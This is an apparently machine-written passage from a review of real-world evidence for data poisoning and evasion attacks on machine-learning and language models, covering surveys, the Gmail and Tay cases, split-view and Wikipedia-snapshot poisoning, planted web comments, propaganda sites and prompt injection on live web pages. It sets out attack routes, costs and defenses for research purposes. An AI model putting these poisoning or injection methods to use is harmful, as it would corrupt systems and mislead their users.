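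### Indirect access

A company can keep its training data private and still take some of it from sources that outsiders can edit. In the 2023 survey, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. Of those respondents, 42% took at least 1% of their data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from them.

This indirect route nearly removes the difference in access. The 42% are about 30% of all respondents. Adding the 6.6% with openly accessible training data gives about 37%, slightly more than the 34.6% whose models were open to black-box evasion. The 37% is an upper estimate of exposure to data poisoning, because some public sources are fixed files that outsiders cannot change. Grosse and colleagues also note that they do not know what quality checks companies apply to public data.

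Attackers can also target companies through third-party models. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained, while only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a popular base model does not need access to these companies' data. However, the backdoor must survive fine-tuning, which the experiments described earlier show is possible but not certain.

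More experienced companies tended to use less public data, as did practitioners who knew more about AI, but the correlations were weak (about −0.24 and −0.23 for training data). Knowledge of security was not significantly related to what outsiders could access. Companies therefore seem to decide on access for other reasons, perhaps based on what their product does.

All these answers describe what practitioners believed about their own systems, and most respondents worked in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about six percentage points, which makes small differences like 4.1% versus 6.6% uncertain but is too small to explain the difference between 6.6% and 39.5%.

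### The poll in which 26% reported poisoning

A 2025 poll suggests that poisoning is already common. According to IO (2025), a company formerly called ISMS.online, 26% of organisations in the UK and US had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning" in the past year. IO sells software for managing security and compliance, so it benefits if companies worry about such attacks. The market research firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 security managers for IO in July and August 2025.

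*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) lists the types of security incident that respondents said their businesses had experienced in the previous 12 months, with data poisoning at 26% and ransomware at 19%. That order is hard to believe, because a ransomware victim receives a demand for money, whereas a poisoning victim has to notice that a model is misbehaving and trace the cause to its training data. None of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks.

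Other answers raise doubts about the poll. 71% of respondents said their organisation had been fined for a data breach or for breaking data protection rules in the past year, which seems far too high. And 86% felt prepared for data poisoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, although researchers have yet to find a defence that works reliably.

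IBM's annual survey of data breaches, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, gives a much lower figure. It found that 13% of breached organisations had suffered a breach through an AI model or application. Of those organisations, 15% reported data poisoning, 21% model evasion and 17% prompt injection, and respondents could give more than one answer. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* puts the full sample at 600 organisations, so about 12 of them, or 2%, reported poisoning. About 16 reported evasion, but the difference is too small to show that evasion was more common.

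IO's figure of 26% is higher than IBM's 2% partly because IBM counted only AI incidents that led to a breach, while IO counted any incident. But every organisation in IBM's sample had suffered a breach of some kind, which should have raised its figure. IBM also sells security products, so commercial interest alone does not explain the difference.

More likely, many of IO's respondents understood "data poisoning" loosely. They managed security and did not necessarily train models. IO's press release describes poisoning as corrupting the data that trains an AI system, but it does not say whether respondents saw that description. They may have been thinking of false documents planted in a search collection, of bad data that nobody planted deliberately, or of failed attempts. Large companies use the term loosely too. *Unmitigated?*, a 2026 review of what the world's largest companies say about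 AI risks, quotes a Mastercard report that defines data poisoning as "deliberate exposure of misleading data to the model", which would include some test-time attacks.

The 26% figure is good evidence that security managers now recognise the term, but not that a quarter of companies have suffered a training-time attack. IBM's later figures do not support so high a rate either. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one in five breached organisations had an attack on an AI model or application. If 15% of those attacks still involved poisoning, about 3% of breached organisations would have been affected.

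### Academic evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent academic surveys are scarce and small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Respondents with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning made no significant difference, but with 12 respondents, even a large difference could easily go undetected. No recent academic survey seems large enough to show whether language models have changed practitioners' views of poisoning and evasion.

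*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) classified security issues that developers had reported in AI projects. It found 63 about model inputs and prompts, including prompt injection, and 29 about data integrity, which covers tampering and poor-quality data that could lead to poisoning. In one case, developers of the Open Assistant chatbot worried that people running untrusted machines for the project could alter its data. These counts suggest that developers now deal with test-time problems more, but developers can only report problems they notice.

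### How far access explains the attention to evasion

Many companies let outsiders query their models and few let them access the training data, which gives researchers a good reason to study black-box evasion. This difference in access explains much less about what researchers did. The standard tests rely heavily on white-box methods such as PGD, whose requirements only 4.1% of the surveyed projects met. If attackers' access had guided researchers, they would have concentrated on attacks that need few queries and no knowledge of the parameters.

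The timing also counts against the access explanation. Carlini's list had passed 1,000 papers by 2019, four years before Grosse and colleagues measured what outsiders could reach. Researchers may have guessed correctly that inputs were easier to reach, but they were not responding to data. The practitioners Kumar and colleagues interviewed were more worried about poisoning than evasion.

Researchers' choice of which attacks to study probably depended more on their own access than on attackers' access. Researchers can test white-box evasion on a downloaded classifier even if no outsider could obtain the parameters of a bank's fraud detector. Poisoning experiments take more computation than evasion experiments, whether or not real attackers could reach the training data.

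The 2023 figures are a poor guide to either kind of attack on language models, because an outsider can query a public chatbot and can also publish web pages that its developer may train on.

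## Attacks and exposure recorded in live systems

Practitioners can report only the attacks they notice, so other records of live systems are worth checking. These records differ in how much they prove. A confirmed attack shows that someone with a real motive tried to fool or corrupt a working system, though not always that they succeeded. A demonstration shows that researchers could fool or corrupt one, and a measurement of exposure shows how much of a system's data an attacker could reach. News reports often blur these differences, and they tend to say "poisoned training data" when a chatbot has only found a false web page while answering a question.

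### Spam filters that learn from their users

The clearest confirmed attacks on training data targeted Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users' reports of what is and isn't spam. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The false reports are data poisoning in the strict sense because they supply wrong labels. But Bursztein calls the attacks attempts and doesn't say how much spam, if any, they let through.

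Bursztein recommends limiting how much training data any small group of users can contribute, comparing each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing the new one only if it passes a test on carefully chosen examples. The limit works best when a company can tell who supplied each label, which developers who train on web pages usually can't do.

Researchers have demonstrated worse harm than spammers are known to have caused. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless, and could also stop a victim from receiving particular legitimate e-mails.

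### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay may not have been poisoned, although it is the most famous supposed case of poisoning. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the AI Incident Database. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

Microsoft's statement did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Tay would have repeated phrases on request even if Microsoft had frozen the model, so that part was a test-time attack. If Tay later used the phrases with other people because it had learned them, that was poisoning. The public evidence doesn't show how many of the offensive tweets came from each type of attack. Tay is therefore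 weak evidence about training-time attacks, though it is good evidence that strangers will abuse a chatbot and has influenced what companies fear.

### Malicious files in model repositories

A model downloaded from a public repository can be dangerous because of the network itself or because of the file that stores it. Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can run code when a user opens the file, and attackers have used this to hide ordinary malware in model files. Security companies often call such files "backdoored" because the code can give an attacker control of the user's computer. The network inside may still be normal, and a safer file format would prevent the attack.

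A backdoor in the network's parameters would remain after the change of format, and a malware scanner would not find it. There seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal distributing a model with such a backdoor.

### Buying part of a dataset

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigates how an outsider could do so.

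Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names in these lists have since expired. Anyone can buy one and serve a different image at the old address, with the original caption still attached. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's users see something different from what its maintainers saw.

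The table gives their measurements for six datasets. All the figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset and year | Entries | On expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
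| FaceScrub, 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of it for $1,000, because collecting the data had taken nearly a year.

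To check that people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they answered the requests only with error messages.

The researchers tested the effect on a model separately, on their own computers. They replaced 1,000 LAION-400M images, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. They chose images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total. The model misclassified a target image in 60% of trials. Another version of the attack made a safety filter flag a target image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Together, the measurements and the experiment come close to a complete attack, except that nobody else's model was poisoned.

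### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The second route uses Wikipedia. Developers train on downloaded snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month by going through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before its turn gets the text into the snapshot permanently, even though editors usually revert vandalism on the live site within minutes.

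Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot would reach most articles. Using these predictions and records of how quickly editors revert changes, they estimated that the snapshot could capture malicious edits in 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Limits on editing and bans on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures. The estimates measure only exposure, since Carlini and colleagues did not edit any articles or train a model on poisoned ones.

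### What dataset maintainers changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten original datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes of their images. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three similar datasets published after their first warning still had no hashes.

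Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning but discards a lot of harmless data. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the images that no longer matched. A developer who wants as much data as possible has a reason to skip the check.

Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught on English Wikipedia from 50% to 90%.

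### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a random page in that archive would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through Dolma 3's filters:

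$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At this rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Most would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who visited only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 attempts, provided the sites accepted the comments and the crawler returned to those pages.

However, the 250-document backdoor used much longer texts. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so matching the amount of poisoned text in that experiment would take more than 8,000 comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the text meant to cause gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. Planted comments therefore look better suited to spreading opinions than to creating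 backdoors. Advertisements did not work because their text doesn't appear in the pages that Common Crawl saves.

### Artists and activists

Nightshade lets artists alter their pictures slightly before posting them, so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns the wrong thing. Even a huge dataset may contain few pictures of any one subject, and the poisoned pictures compete only with those. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a small number of poisoned images can significantly change what a text-to-image model produces. This is a laboratory result, and nobody seems to have shown that artists' use of the tool has damaged a commercial model.

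Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, targets AI companies in general. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead web crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with deliberate errors. Futurism reported that the project's members want to damage AI because they consider it a threat to humanity and that, according to an insider, they work for major US AI companies. Nobody has reported an effect on a trained model. Bad code without a trigger is indiscriminate poisoning, which clean data dilutes, so the project would probably need to supply a large share of the code a model learns from. Developers could also block the source once they identify it.

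Activists have had more visible success at test time. In June 2026, AI-generated results on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) attributed this partly to the AI's own mistakes and partly to a Reddit group that spreads false stories to mislead AI models. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models to summarise search results, so the planted story most likely reached the answer through a search.

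In a similar case, a technology journalist published a made-up ranking of reporters who are good at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because developers do not retrain and release their main models within a day of a web page appearing. The case is still often described as poisoned training data, and Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents it as an example of how easy such poisoning is.

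### Propaganda sites

The Pravda network is the most serious alleged campaign to target training data. It consists of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual language model, cites a count of 3.6 million articles in 2024 and says their main purpose was apparently to flood training data. The model's developers excluded the network's sites from its training data.

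In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's (2025) headline for the story was about training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025, it collected 416 answers from four chatbots to questions about such claims. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that reputable news outlets had not covered. The audit concludes that the chatbots used these sites because their searches found little else. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false.

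The audit's explanation is convincing for the cited pages, but it does not rule out an effect on training. Poisoned training data would also have the most influence on obscure topics, where little other text contradicts it. A model that had learned a false claim could repeat it without citing a source.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) offers better evidence about training. It found material from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and a pro-Chinese operation called Glassbridge in Common Crawl. In some cases, a major model with downloadable parameters could reproduce such material almost word for word. A model run without a search tool can do this only if it memorised the text, so this is good evidence that the model was trained on propaganda, but not that its answers to ordinary questions changed. DFRLab also writes that only full retraining can remove poison, which is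 too strong given the experiments in which fine-tuning weakened it.

Propaganda can affect a model even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in a large open collection of web text, where they made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text. A study summarised in *State Media Influences LLM Responses* found that Chinese state media significantly influences language models' answers in Chinese. This makes it plausible that a deliberate campaign could work, at least in languages with little other text online.

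### Evasion and prompt injection

Evasion of spam and malware filters is so common that people sell services for it. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against all the major antivirus programs, and others that disguise files and guarantee that they will escape detection. One spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several copies of an attachment, and put the names of many reputable websites in the first copy, which the filter would read without the recipient seeing it. Attackers like these don't need gradients or access to parameters, because they can keep trying until a message gets through.

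Prompt injection is newer, and the public record consists largely of attempts. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for injections in Common Crawl, which collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google looked for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but they were crude, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search covered few social media pages and would have missed injections with unusual wording.

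A search by the security company Forcepoint also found injections on live websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 techniques in *Fooling AI Agents*. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42's findings included the first observed use of prompt injection to evade an AI system that reviews advertisements. Google and these security companies all sell products that such attacks could affect or that protect against them, though Google's account is restrained.

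### Why few poisonings are on record

A single output can reveal successful evasion. For example, when a spam message reaches someone's inbox, the company can run its filter on that message again. Instructions planted on a web page also remain visible to anyone who searches for them.

A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses its trigger, and even then the model's owner may blame an ordinary error or an unusual prompt. An owner who suspects poisoning may still be unable to find the examples responsible among billions of documents, or to tell whether anyone planted them. The Gmail attacks are on record partly because Google could see the false reports arrive.

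A lack of recorded poisoning attacks is weak evidence that none have succeeded. If each successful poisoning had a 1% chance of being discovered, 100 of them would all go undiscovered with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, but it is probably much lower for backdoors than for spam. Some evasion also goes unnoticed, such as an injection that quietly copies a user's data.

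Poisoning could still be rare. Evasion can benefit an attacker the same day, while a poisoner may wait months for a model that might never be trained on the planted data. The shortage of known cases is consistent with poisoning being rare, but also with hidden backdoors being fairly common.

Searching for traces that an attack must leave is more informative. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. By comparing image content, they found only one among the CC-3M domains hosting more than ten images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found no suspicious purchases in LAION-400M either, although they could inspect only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images. This is evidence that attackers had made little use of expired domains in CC-3M by then, but the search could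 not detect poison that someone had published on their own website from the start.
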